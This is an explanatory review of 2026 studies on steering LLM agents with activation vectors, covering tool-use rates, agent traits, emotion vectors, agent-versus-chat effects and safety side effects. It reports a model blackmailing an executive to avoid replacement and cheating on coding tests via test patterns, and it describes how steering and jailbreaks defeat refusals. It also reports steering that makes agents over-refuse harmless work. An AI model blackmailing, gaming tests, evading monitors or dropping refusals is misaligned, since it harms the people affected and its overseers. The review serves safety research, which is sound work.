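An agent is a model that works through a task by calling tools, such as a web search or a payment form, and reading what they return. If the shopping assistant isn't sure that an old charger fits a new laptop, it can look up the part number, ask its user, stop, or just buy the charger. Its choice shows how cautious it is. In several studies from 2026, researchers steered agents and counted such actions. The vectors often changed behaviour a great deal, but the change didn't always match the vector's name.

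### Steering the decision to call a tool

A model calls a tool by writing a specially formatted request. The program around the model, called the harness, carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input. In many models, every request begins with the same special token, so the probability of that token at the start of a reply indicates how likely the model is to call a tool.

Chen, Siu and colleagues (2026), in *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering*, built a vector from the model's probability of calling a tool. They gave five open models a search engine, a calculator and Python, with a prompt that allowed tools but didn't require them. For each type of question, they took the 10% of prompts on which the model was most likely to call a tool and the 10% on which it was least likely, and computed the difference between the two groups' mean activations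 at the last token. This method didn't require them to label which questions needed a tool.

Without steering, Qwen3-4B called a tool on 7% of questions. Adding the vector at strength 2 raised this to 82%, and subtracting it at the same strength lowered it to zero. In the other four models, adding the vector raised the rate to 100% and subtracting it lowered the rate to zero, even in one that had called a tool on 83% of questions without steering. Strong settings also produced broken calls, some of them to tools that didn't exist.

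The extra calls can improve accuracy. With a live search engine, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on questions about obscure subjects rose from 29% with no searches to 56% at about 1.1 searches per question. Unlike a vector that raises confidence, one that raises tool use lets the model look up facts. The gain would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because these questions came from the 10% of the dataset with the least-viewed subjects, where a search is most likely to help.

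### Unfamiliar tools and longer tasks

An operator who gives the assistant a new tool will want the existing vector to work on it too. Chen and colleagues tested their vector on six tools that were not used to build it, including email, weather and a company database. Subtracting the vector made the model hundreds of millions of times less likely to call each tool as its first action, and for five of the six it worked better than a vector built for that tool alone. They tested only suppression on these tools, so it is unclear whether adding the vector would make a model use a new tool when it should.

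In *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-8B both toward and away from calling tools. They used pairs of coding requests that differ in one verb. The model called a tool when asked to "write" a function and replied in text when asked to "discuss" it. The researchers averaged the difference in activations over 300 pairs and applied the resulting vector at a single token and layer. On new pairs, adding the vector turned every text reply into a tool call, and subtracting it did the reverse. The vector was just as effective for web searches, database queries and emails once they adjusted its length for each.

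The control was much weaker in realistic tasks. In a customer-service benchmark for a telecoms company, the model had 16 to 43 tools and had already read at least 5,000 tokens of conversation and instructions. Adding the vector produced a call on 70.0% of the turns where the model would have replied in text. Random vectors of the same length changed at most 1.5% of decisions, so the effect is real. But subtracting the vector stopped only 36.7% of the calls the model would have made. At that rate, an operator who relied on it to stop an agent from making payments would see nearly two-thirds of them go through.

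Gong and colleagues measured only whether a reply began with a tool call, not whether the model chose the right tool, filled in the request correctly or finished the task. Both studies also skipped the written reasoning in models that normally produce it before acting. Many current agents reason at length before they act, so steering at the start of the reply may have less effect on their actions.

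The wording of the harness instructions also affects the result. With the full instructions, Qwen3-8B had an 85% chance of calling a tool on a neutral request and a 0.4% chance on a request to discuss something. When the researchers deleted the template showing how to format a call, both chances fell to almost zero. When they kept only the template, both rose above 99%. Tidying up these instructions could therefore change the agent's behaviour more than the steering does, and would also change the starting point that the vector is added to.

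### Whether the vector encodes tool use

If a model stored its decision about whether to call a tool along the tool-use vector, the activation's position along that vector would determine how often the model calls one. Chen and colleagues tested this by clamping the activation at fixed positions. The table shows the share of questions on which each model then called a tool, with positions in standard deviations from the model's usual average.

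| Position along the vector | Qwen3-4B | Gemma 4 E4B |
|---|---|---|
| No edit | 5% | 37% |
| −2 | 1% | 1% |
| 0 (usual average) | 3% | 61% |
| +2 | 11% | 100% |
| +3 | 16% | 100% |
| Vector projected out | 11% | 90% |

Gemma responds almost as the simple account predicts. In Qwen, even clamping to a position far above the average produces calls on only 16% of questions, compared with 82% when the researchers added the vector at strength 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model needs differences between questions to make its decision, and that clamping erases them. Alternatively, adding the vector at strength 2 may push the model far outside its natural range, as steering with the "unknown entity" feature did.

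In the last row, projecting out the "tool-use direction" made both models call tools more often, which would surprise an operator who wanted fewer calls. Their usual position along this direction is below zero, so projecting it out moves them up to zero. Gemma's tool-call rate rose from 37% to 90%.

*Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026), an earlier study by the same group, gives further reasons for doubt. The models it studied began each step with a heading such as "Reasoning", "Code", "Search" or "AskUser". The researchers subtracted the average activation at tool headings from the average at reasoning headings, so that adding the resulting vector would suppress tool use. Activations at tool steps tended to form two groups, with a substantial share pointing towards the vector, whereas all of them should have pointed away from it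 if it encoded tool use.

In Llama 3.1 70B, a trained probe separated code steps from reasoning steps perfectly, but its direction was much worse than the difference in means for reducing tool calls. Steering along the probe's direction left 1.24 tool calls per maths question, while steering with the difference in means left 0.24.

#### The cost of fewer calls

These models could often answer maths questions without tools. Llama 3.1 8B's tool calls fell from 1.93 to 0.35 per question, while its accuracy fell only from 51% to 48%. On questions that need up-to-date information, its searches fell from 2.05 to 1.50 per question and its accuracy fell from 56% to 45%.

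Fewer searches can't fully explain why accuracy fell. Mistral Nemo's accuracy on these questions dropped from 59% to 47% after steering, even though it searched about as often as before (1.20 times per question, against 1.19). The vector must have damaged something else, such as what the model searched for or how it used the results, and counting searches alone would not have revealed this damage.

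The same problem appears when the model asks the user questions. On vague requests, steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's questions from 3.77 to 1.32 per task, and its main score for recovering the missing details fell from 55 to 16. Projecting the vector out raised the number of questions to 4.20, but the score still fell to 15. The shopping assistant could likewise learn less from its user even while asking more questions.

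### Five traits and one shared tendency

In *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*, Yap (2026) built separate steering vectors for autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, risk calibration and deference in a Qwen 3.5 model with 35 billion parameters. For each trait, Yap wrote prompts meant to bring it out strongly or weakly, trained a probe on sparse autoencoder (SAE) features to distinguish the two sets, and used the SAE's decoder to turn the probe's weights into a steering vector.

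The steered model then attempted 50 tasks, with up to five turns each and tools for searching, running code, reading and writing files, and asking the user. Yap measured each trait from simple counts. A run is deferential if the model asks the user a question and autonomous otherwise. Tool use is the number of calls to the other tools, and persistence is the number of turns. Risk is the share of tool calls that run code or write a file.

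To compare such different measures, Yap uses an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (average with steering − average without steering) / typical spread between runs

For example, the autonomy vector at strength 2 lowered the average number of questions to the user from 1.04 to 0.12 per task. The standard deviations were 1.65 and 0.33, which combine to about 1.2, so d is about −0.92/1.2, or −0.77. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. d measures the size of the change relative to the ordinary variation between runs. It doesn't show whether the change was good or whether the measure captures what its name suggests.

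The table gives d for each vector at strength 2. It omits deference because the deference score is always the negative of the autonomy score.

| Vector added | Autonomy | Tool use | Persistence | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.45 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | −0.52 | 0.47 |
| Risk calibration | 1.29 | 0.26 | −0.49 | 0.40 |
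| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.65 |

All five vectors made the model ask its user less often, and none had its largest effect on the behavior it targeted. The persistence vector shortened runs and the deference vector reduced deference, the opposite of their intended effects. Yap concludes that all five mainly change a single tendency to act independently instead of deferring to the user.

#### What the "risk" vector did

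The risk vector's effect on autonomy (d = 1.29) was more than three times its effect on the risk measure. On a yes-or-no measure, d would be 1.29 if the share of runs in which the model asked no questions rose from 54% to 100%. A starting share of 54% also fits the other autonomy figures, so the risk vector probably stopped the model from asking its user anything.

A run in which the agent calls no tools counts as autonomous because it contains no question, so a model can score as more autonomous without doing more by itself. In the result Yap lists as the risk vector's best, 70% of runs had no tool calls, compared with 38% without steering, and the number of useful calls did not rise. The persistence vector failed in much the same way. A tendency to act without asking therefore describes the autonomy, tool-use and deference vectors fairly well, but the risk and persistence vectors seem mostly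 to have suppressed activity.

An operator who turned up a setting labelled "risk" on this model would therefore get an agent that stops checking with its user and often stops working. Testing the vector only on choices between stated gambles would not have revealed these effects. Yap tested only positive strengths, so turning the setting down might not make the agent check with its user again. The measure of risk is also crude, since saving a draft and overwriting a customer database both count as writing a file.

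Inspecting the vectors would not have revealed this in advance either. They are nearly at right angles to one another, with a highest cosine similarity of 0.086, and the risk probe predicted its trait as well as the tool-use probe from the same layer predicted its own. As with refusal, different directions can lead to the same behaviour. However, Yap did not test random vectors, so some of the shared effect might occur with any vector of this size. At strength 5, the autonomy vector stopped all tool calls.

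The vectors encouraged different kinds of action. Without steering, 78% of the model's tool calls were questions to the user and none ran code. With the autonomy vector at strength 2, 48% of calls ran code. With the tool-use vector at strength 3, 88% were web searches, and the total number of calls more than tripled. Both settings produce an agent that rarely asks the user questions, but running code without asking can do far more damage than searching too much.

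### Desperation, calm and misconduct

An operator could also change an agent's caution by accident, with a vector meant to change its tone. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found vectors for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion. To get each vector, the researchers averaged the activations over that word's stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. They also removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

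The vectors respond to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking a painkiller, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose in the message rose to dangerous levels, though the rest of the message stayed the same. The vectors also affect the model's choices. The researchers asked the model to choose between pairs of activities and steered it while it read some of the options. Steering with "blissful" raised an activity's rating by 212 points on the Elo scale used in chess, enough to raise its chance of being chosen from 50% to 77%. The researchers do not claim that the model feels anything.

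Anthropic's research summary, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes what steering did in two tests of misconduct. In the first, the model is an email assistant at a fictional company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. The released version rarely does this.

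Adding the "desperate" vector raised the blackmail rate, and adding "calm" lowered it. Subtracting "nervous" also raised the rate, so nervousness seems to have been part of what restrained the model in this test. This matters for anyone who wants a bolder agent, because reducing nervousness is a natural way to try to stop an assistant from hedging.

"Anger" had a less regular effect. A moderate amount increased blackmail, but at high strengths the model revealed the affair to the whole company, which destroyed its leverage. A tester who counted only blackmail could have seen the rate fall and concluded that the agent was becoming safer.

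The second test used programming tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. One task required a function to sum a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. The model could still pass by writing code that exploited a pattern in the test cases but would fail on other lists. Steering towards "desperate" increased this cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

Subtracting "calm" and adding "desperate" increased cheating by about the same amount. With less calm, the model's text included outbursts in capital letters and questions about whether it was supposed to cheat. With more desperation, its reasoning sometimes read as composed and methodical. A supervisor who looked for signs of agitation in the agent's reasoning would have caught the runs with outbursts but missed the composed ones. In both cases, a monitor can check the code by running it on inputs that the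 tests leave out.

Anthropic suggests monitoring the emotion vectors for early warnings, which could work even if it doesn't provide a way to stop the behaviour. *Emotion steering moves cheat*, a follow-up on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, reports that steering with calm and confidence moved the cheating rate between 4% and 44% in its main scenario. But suppressing a trained probe that predicted cheating did not reduce the cheating rate.

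### From chat to agent

Most developers choose a steering strength by testing single replies in chat. In *Present but Rescaled*, Pinto (2026) tested whether such a strength has the same effect in an agent. Pinto gave models identical harmful requests in an ordinary chat and in a ReAct harness, where the model writes a thought, calls a tool, reads the result and continues. In both settings, a refusal vector built from chat prompts pushed the model to comply.

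The comparison is a ratio:

T = (change in behaviour in the agent) / (change in behaviour in chat)

If steering makes a model grant 20 more harmful requests per 100 in chat and 40 more as an agent, T is 2. The table gives the results from July 2026.

| Model | T | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.00 | 1.68 to 2.43 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.41 | 1.14 to 1.77 |
| Qwen2 7B | 1.26 | 0.96 to 1.66 |
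| OLMo 2 7B | 1.24 | 0.99 to 1.55 |
| Starling 7B | 1.14 | 0.92 to 1.43 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.43 | 0.29 to 0.60 |

The same kind of edit was twice as effective in agent tasks as in chat for one model, and less than half as effective for another. For three models, the data don't rule out that the edit is equally effective in both settings.

Steering towards refusal gave an even larger gap between chat and agent. In Qwen2.5 7B, it increased refusals of harmless requests at least 3.68 times as much in the agent as in chat, and the agent refused nearly all of them. The same strength can therefore have added at most about 27 refusals per 100 requests in chat. An operator who saw the chat result might have accepted the setting as fairly cautious and then deployed an agent that did almost nothing. In Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, a vector meant to cause refusals had only about 6% as much effect in the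 agent as in chat.

Pinto measured the vector's push on the later layers in three models and found it was 83% to 116% as strong in the agent as in chat. However, the push changed behaviour by a different amount in the agent. This difference appeared as soon as the model read the ReAct format, before any tool had returned a result, so it did not come from a growing transcript diluting the vector. Removing the refusal direction from Qwen's weights, instead of steering against it, had about the same effect in chat and in the agent.

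Pinto's later analysis found that whether an effect grows or shrinks in the agent depends on the steering strength as well as the model, which revises the July picture. For example, if strengths of 1, 2 and 3 make a model grant 10, 40 and 80 more harmful requests per 100 in chat, and 30, 50 and 60 more as an agent, then T, the agent increase divided by the chat increase, is 3, 1.25 and 0.75. T crossed 1 like this in every case that Pinto could score, so no model has a single conversion factor between chat and agent.

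The later analysis instead compares the steering strength needed to produce the same level of behaviour in chat and agent settings. Among five cases with a clear shift, the agent needed less strength than chat in four. In the fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, it needed more, but this result is fragile because its interval excludes zero under only one of two curve-fitting methods.

Nobody yet knows how to calculate the shift in advance. The difference in activation length between the two settings predicted the wrong direction for Llama. Pinto also predicted from internal measurements, before running the test, that Gemma 3 12B would need stronger steering as an agent, but it needed weaker steering. There is similar uncertainty about gated steering, because a detector tuned on short prompts will have to work on long transcripts.

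Even the choice of which tokens to steer may not carry over. In Yap's model, steering only while the model read the prompt kept part of the effect on whether it asked or acted, but steering only while it wrote its replies had no effect. For refusal, Pinto found that steering had to continue while the model wrote. The models and behaviours differ, so both results may be right.

### Testing the whole task

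Operators therefore have to test a steering strength in the harness that customers will use, with the same instructions, tools and message format, and test it again whenever any of these changes. They should measure the dose curve in that harness, because the best strength in chat may be too weak or far too strong there. Pinto's experiments don't go this far, because they score whether the model's text complies or refuses, not whether an agent finishes a harmful job.

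Each run should cover a whole task, and the operator needs to count completed work, harmful actions and needless stops. For the shopping assistant, completed work is the share of users who end up with the right laptop. Harmful actions include buying the wrong laptop or paying without permission. A stop is needless if the assistant ends the run or waits for the user when it already has what it needs. The assistant may need to ask which of two 14-inch laptops the user meant, but asking again after the user has answered counts as a needless stop.

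Using these counts together, a tester can find failures that a single rate would miss. An agent that neither asks questions nor acts may look autonomous, but it completes no work. An agent that exposes a secret instead of using it for blackmail has still caused harm, if the tester judges harm by what happened to people rather than by a list of expected offences.

The operator can then weigh harmful actions against needless stops, as with wrong answers and abstentions, but detecting rare harms takes many runs. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks, a test of 50 tasks, the number Yap ran at each setting, has a 61% chance of missing it. With 300 tasks, the chance falls to about 5%.

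## Testing whether steering weakens other safeguards

A pharmacy that wants its helpline model to stop refusing ordinary questions about painkillers can steer it against refusal and count how many of those questions it now answers. That count doesn't measure whether the model has also become more willing to help someone poison a relative. In each of three recent audits of this kind of side effect, some vectors built for harmless purposes made models comply with harmful requests more often. In one of the audits, even random vectors did.

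### Random directions and unrelated features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered open models in random directions to see how easily this would stop them refusing harmful requests. They used the 100 requests in the JailbreakBench benchmark, all of which the unsteered models refused. For each model, they drew 1,000 random vectors and added them one at a time at the middle layer while the model read the request and wrote its reply. They chose steering strengths that hardly affected general knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the strength was 0.75 times the typical activation length, which lowered accuracy on the MMLU exam by less than 1%. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 0.5 times the typical length.

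Llama granted 4.6% of the harmful requests and Qwen 3.8%, averaged over all vectors and requests. Rates varied widely by topic, with Llama granting 13% of requests involving fraud but only 0.1% of those involving sexual content. The current version of *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering raised the share of harmful requests granted from zero to between 1% and 13% across models and prompts. Some summaries still give an older range of 2% to 27%.

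The researchers also steered Llama with 1,000 SAE features, and the overall rate was again 4.6%. But they added the features at a later layer than the random vectors, and later layers were less vulnerable in their tests. When they used the same layer and strength for both on a single request about bomb-making, the features succeeded one to four percentage points more often than the random vectors.

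Of the 1,000 features, 817 made Llama grant at least one of the 100 requests, and 353 made it grant at least five. These counts are no higher than the 4.6% average implies. If every feature had a 4.6% chance of making Llama grant each request, about 99% of features would get at least one request granted, and about 49% would get at least five.

More worryingly, some of the most harmful features have labels that seem unrelated to safety. The worst, which broke refusal on 35 requests, represents modal verbs such as "might", and another represents brand identity. A feature that broke refusal in one category of harm was seldom much more likely than average to break it in another, so a short safety test could easily miss a harmful feature. The researchers also steered Llama with the "brand identity" feature through a public interface run by the interpretability company Goodfire. At the default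 settings, the model wrote a scam email that it would normally refuse to write.

### Vectors for compliance and for JSON

Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, studied a setting in which a developer steers a model to make it more useful and outsiders can only send it prompts. They built a compliance vector from 100 harmless instructions, pairing each with the opening of a refusal and the opening of a helpful reply. They built a second vector to make the model answer in JSON, a structured format that programs can read, by taking the difference in means between 400 requests with and without an instruction to use JSON.

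Both vectors worked as intended in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. In Llama 3, the compliance vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to zero. But it also raised the share of harmful requests that the model complied with from 2% to 38.5%, measured on the 400 requests in the HarmBench benchmark. In Llama 2, the JSON vector raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but it also raised compliance with harmful requests from zero to 11.5%.

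Steering also made existing jailbreak methods more successful. On Llama 2, the success rate of one automated method, CoP, rose from 77% to 95% with the compliance vector and to 89% with the JSON vector. The results for two other methods are weaker evidence because they cover only 50 requests. With the JSON vector, for example, the success rate of PAIR rose from 10% to 14%, a difference of two requests.

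The measured loss depends heavily on which judge scores the responses. Two automatic judges scored each model's responses to harmful requests from another benchmark, SorryBench. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of requests judged as refused without steering, with the compliance vector and with the JSON vector, in that order.

| Model | Small general refusal classifier | Judge model trained for SorryBench |
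|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 85 / 79 / 75 | 90 / 83 / 86 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25 / 11 / 23 | 86 / 30 / 83 |
| Gemma 7B | 85 / 53 / 70 | 90 / 68 / 85 |

Refusals fell in all 12 comparisons. Depending on the judge, unsteered Llama 3 refused 25% or 86% of the requests, and compliance steering lowered that rate by 14 or 56 points, respectively. The JSON vector lowered refusal rates by 2 to 15 points, less than the compliance vector did in every comparison except Llama 2 under the small classifier. These figures come from the February preprint of *Steering Externalities*, and the ICML 2026 version extends the finding to vectors for truthfulness and reasoning.

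### Nine behaviours at seven strengths

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for nine behaviours, including sycophancy, hallucination, openness and survival instinct. They built the vectors by contrastive activation addition and applied them at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 to Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

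On plain harmful requests from JailbreakBench, steering usually changed the compliance rate by less than 15 percentage points. When the requests included one of two simple jailbreak templates, the changes ranged from a 50-point fall to a 57-point rise. Reversing a steering vector's sign roughly reversed its effect.

It was hard to predict a vector's effect from its name. Steering towards sycophancy or openness generally made jailbreaks more successful, as one might guess, but steering towards coordinating with other AIs or opposing LGBTQ rights made them less successful. Steering towards opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. *SteeringControl* (2025), a comparison of five steering methods on two models, also found that side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target behaviour, so finding no side effects with one combination is weak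 evidence that another has none.

### Why refusals are lost

#### Overlap with the refusal direction

Adding a steering vector that points partly against the refusal direction also weakens refusal. Li and colleagues measured each behaviour vector's cosine similarity with the refusal direction and checked how well that similarity predicted the vector's effect on jailbreaks. To test whether the overlap caused the effect, they projected the refusal direction out of each vector before steering the model.

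The table gives the results for one of the two jailbreak templates. The last two columns show the change in the jailbreak's success rate in percentage points, ignoring sign and averaged across behaviours and strengths.

| Model | Correlation between overlap and effect | Average change, original vector | Average change, overlap removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 2.8 | 2.1 |
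| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 13.5 | 11.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 20.6 | 17.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 12.7 | 10.2 |

In five of the six models, a vector's overlap with the refusal direction predicts its effect very well, and vectors with more overlap protect more against the jailbreak. But removing the overlap reduced the effect in those models by only 16% to 24%. If the overlap were the whole cause, removing it should have eliminated almost all of the effect.

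Li and colleagues suggest two reasons. Refusal may depend on several directions, so removing one leaves the others. Later layers may also turn the rest of the vector back into a push along the refusal direction. In the version published in July 2026, they therefore attribute the effect to a refusal "subspace", which can contain many directions. The overlap may also be partly a symptom rather than a cause, because vectors that make a model more agreeable may share several properties that weaken refusal. Nine vectors per model are too few to separate the effects of these properties.

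Overlap with the refusal direction explains even less of the loss of refusal caused by SAE features. The 30 features that broke refusal on the most requests had an average similarity of only 0.027 with that direction.

#### Activations outside their usual range

Strong steering may move activations outside the range covered in training, where the model's learned refusals no longer work reliably. This would explain why even random vectors weaken refusals and why a feature that breaks refusal on one request usually fails on another. It also fits the effect of steering strength. When random vectors were twice as long as a typical activation, they made Llama comply with the bomb-making request 18% of the time. Korznikov and colleagues found early and middle layers the most vulnerable, and think steering there disrupts the process that determines whether the model refuses.

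The evidence is indirect, because none of the audits measured how far steered activations were from ordinary ones. The JSON result also suggests that this distance is not the only factor. Xiong and colleagues adjusted the steering strength so that each activation's position along the JSON vector matched the average for requests that ask for JSON. Refusals still fell at that position, which is normal in itself but may be unusual for a harmful request.

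#### A different opening

Xiong and colleagues think much of the damage happens in the first few tokens of the reply, where a model typically either apologises or starts to help. The probability of a whole reply is

P(reply) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

Suppose a model opens 95% of its replies to harmful requests with a refusal, and gives harmful help in 80% of the rest. It then complies with 4% of harmful requests (0.05 × 0.8). If steering cuts refusing openings to 55%, the model complies with 36% (0.45 × 0.8), even though steering hasn't changed how the model behaves after the opening.

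To look for this pattern, the researchers compared the next-token probabilities of steered and unsteered models at each point in harmful replies written by another model. The difference was largest in the first few tokens and then quickly levelled off. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because any vector might change the opening most, since later words are easier to predict from the text so far. Steering only the later tokens would be a more direct test. Some of Korznikov and colleagues' examples don't fit the explanation. When steered with the "brand identity" feature, Llama first said it wouldn't write a scam email, then supplied one as a sample.

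Steering may also make a model's activations for harmful requests resemble those for harmless ones. Xiong and colleagues plotted Llama 3's activations at layer 30 in two dimensions and drew a line between harmful and harmless requests. With either vector, about 60% of harmful requests fell on the harmless side. They caution that such plots are only illustrative. But if the result holds in the full activations, a monitor that uses them to detect harmful requests could fail along with the model's refusals.

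### What to expect from confidence and caution vectors

None of the three audits steered confidence or risk appetite. The closest case is the compliance vector. It is a severe case because contrasting refusing and helpful openings produces essentially a refusal vector with its sign reversed. Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied the pharmacy's problem more directly in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*. When they steered models to reduce over-refusal, the models became easier to jailbreak.

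Itai and colleagues also provide direct evidence for abstention. They found that steering whether a model abstains from questions it lacks the knowledge to answer also affects whether it refuses harmful requests. Operators should therefore expect a vector that makes a model answer more questions to also make it comply with some harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

We can only infer that confidence vectors weaken refusal, and we don't know by how much. The effect probably depends on steering strength. Suppose a confidence vector had a similarity of −0.19 with the refusal direction, matching the size of the overlap between missing knowledge and harm in Qwen3-4B. Adding the vector at 6% of the activation's length, the most that Kumaran and colleagues used, would move the activation against refusal by about 1% of its length. At 75%, the most that Miao and Ungar used, it would move it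 by 14%. An operator can use this calculation to reject a vector but not to approve one, because most of the damage in Li and colleagues' tests remained after they removed the overlap. These studies don't support even a rough estimate for risk appetite.

### Losses in accuracy and coherence

Operators usually test the quality of a model's answers, but these tests often don't reveal lost refusals. The random vectors that broke Llama's refusals barely affected its MMLU score. The compliance vector even improved all three models' scores in a comparison of answer quality that used GPT-4.

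Strong steering can still seriously damage a model's abilities. In Sheng and colleagues' tests, the constant refusal vector severely reduced performance on school maths.

Li and colleagues describe the changes in accuracy in their audit as typically below 5%, but Llama 2's MMLU score fell by as much as 8.5 points, and Qwen2.5 7B's rose by as much as 12.3. The rise probably reflects the format of the answers, since the 7B model scored only 46% without steering, while the smaller 3B version scored 67%. Gemma scored 22.0% at every setting, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so its test could hardly have revealed a loss. Each Qwen model's trivia score was also the same to one decimal place at every setting, which suggests that the trivia test wasn't sensitive to steering.

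Studies count incoherent replies differently, which makes their safety figures harder to compare. Suppose 100 harmful requests produce 10 harmful replies, 40 refusals and 50 incoherent replies. Korznikov and colleagues count incoherent replies as safe and would report a harmful reply rate of 10%, while Li and colleagues exclude them and would report 20%. In Falcon3 7B, the success rate of random vectors on the bomb-making request peaked at 3% and then fell as stronger steering made the text incoherent, so the fall isn't evidence that the model's safeguards recovered.

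### Limiting the damage

The simplest precaution is to steer less strongly. On the bomb-making request, SAE features broke Llama's refusal 1% of the time at a strength of 0.75 and 0.2% of the time at 0.5. Vu and Nguyen's rotations preserve the activation's length, but a wide rotation is still a large edit because it changes the activation's direction as much as adding a long vector does.

A developer can also include harmful requests when building the vector. Xiong and colleagues made a version of the compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful openings and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. With this vector, Llama 3 complied with 5% of HarmBench requests, compared with 36% under the original compliance vector and 4% without steering. But the new vector reduced refusals of harmless requests only from 2% to 1%. A model that refuses more harmless requests, such as Gemma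 at 18%, would better show whether the safer vector is still useful.

Another option is to repair an existing vector. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* describes a search for the part of a vector that weakens safety, with limits on how much the repair may reduce the intended effect or increase false refusals. The search finds a single direction, and removing it from the vector restores safety even against kinds of attack that the search didn't use. This works much better than removing the refusal direction, as Li and colleagues did, probably because the search chooses a direction for its effect on safety instead of assuming which one matters. Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026), in *OPIUM*, optimise a replacement vector to match reference behaviour on two sets of prompts, aiming to limit both lost refusals and over-refusal.

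Selective steering would help if a detector could switch off the compliance vector for harmful requests. Suppose the detector catches 80% of them, and steering raises the share of harmful requests the model grants from 2% to 38.5%, as in Llama 3. The model would then grant about 9% of harmful requests (0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 38.5%). The real figure could be higher, because the requests a detector misses are often disguised as harmless, and the model may be more likely to grant those too.

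### Tests for a changed setting

Xiong and colleagues recommend treating a steering vector like a software patch and retesting the model whenever the vector, layers or strength changes. The tester should run the same prompts with steering on and off, using the same harness and judge, and have people check a sample of the judge's decisions.

| Test | What to run | Signs of trouble with steering on |
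|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Several hundred requests from every category the service should refuse, both plain and with standard jailbreak benchmarks | More harmful replies, including ones that open with a disclaimer |
| Harmless look-alikes | Harmless prompts that sound risky, such as those in XSTest, and real customer questions | More refusals, or refusals that give a misleading reason |
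| Capability | Knowledge, maths and formatting tasks on which the unsteered model scores well above chance | Lower accuracy, ignored instructions or more broken text |
| Calibration | Questions with known answers, mixed with unanswerable ones | A worse score at the operator's own penalty for wrong answers, or a wider gap between confidence and accuracy |
| Long conversations | Dozens of turns, with some harmful requests near the end | Repetition, forgotten instructions or refusals that fail only late in the conversation |

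The three audits concentrate on the first three rows. Xiong and colleagues say that steering could also harm calibration, but they didn't measure this. On long conversations, Herbster and colleagues found that a constant vector caused more repetition than selective steering did. Refusal is only one safeguard. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) links steering to a broader failure, in which a narrow change to a model leads to misconduct in unrelated areas. An agent therefore also needs the whole-task tests of harmful actions.

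Detecting a low rate of compliance with harmful requests takes many test requests, as it does with rare harms in agents. If a steered model complies with none of 100 harmful requests, its true compliance rate could still be as high as about 3%. With none of 400, the upper limit falls to about 0.7%.

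## How an attacker could push a model to overcommit

Tests for a changed setting are designed to catch accidental damage, so an attacker would choose a change they are likely to miss. Overcommitment is a good candidate because a model can answer or act on too little evidence without producing anything a safety filter would flag.

### Why the output looks ordinary

Suppose an office lets its shopping assistant order spare chargers. A charger that fits saves the office $20 worth of time, and one that doesn't fit wastes $60. Because a mistake loses three times what a success gains, the assistant should order only when it is more than 75% sure the charger will fit. Otherwise it should ask the person who wants the charger, which takes almost no time.

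Out of 100 requests, the assistant is 90% sure about 40 and 60% sure about the other 60, and it is right at those rates. It orders chargers only for the first 40, and 36 of them fit, so the office gains 36 × $20 − 4 × $60 = $480.

Now an attacker adds 20 percentage points to the assistant's confidence. Its confidence in the 60 doubtful requests rises to 80%, so it orders those chargers too. Only 36 of them fit. The office gains $20 on each of those and loses $60 on each of the other 24, for a net loss of $720 on the doubtful requests. Overall, it is $240 worse off than if it had ordered nothing.

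A filter for harmful content wouldn't catch any of the 100 orders, because they are all for ordinary chargers. The problem is how little information the assistant had when it placed an order, and the order doesn't show that. The share of bad orders rises from 10% to 28%, but the office learns this only after people try the chargers. A trade made on little evidence, or a dose stated from a vague memory, would be just as hard to filter.

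### An attacker who holds the weights

Anyone who downloads an open model can steer or retrain it. Researchers had this same access in the experiments on abstention, betting and refusal, so an attacker could use their methods.

Developers can make some edits harder. *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) fine-tunes a model to give longer refusals, which makes it more robust to removal of the refusal direction. *Decoy Direction Optimization* (2026) edits the weights of a finished model for the same purpose. Both methods protect refusal, but a model can overcommit without complying with any harmful request.

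A steered copy affects only the people who use it, but the weights can also help someone attack another company's service that runs the same model. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, using models that answer questions about images. They used the weights to compute small changes to an image that altered the model's confidence without changing a single character of its answer.

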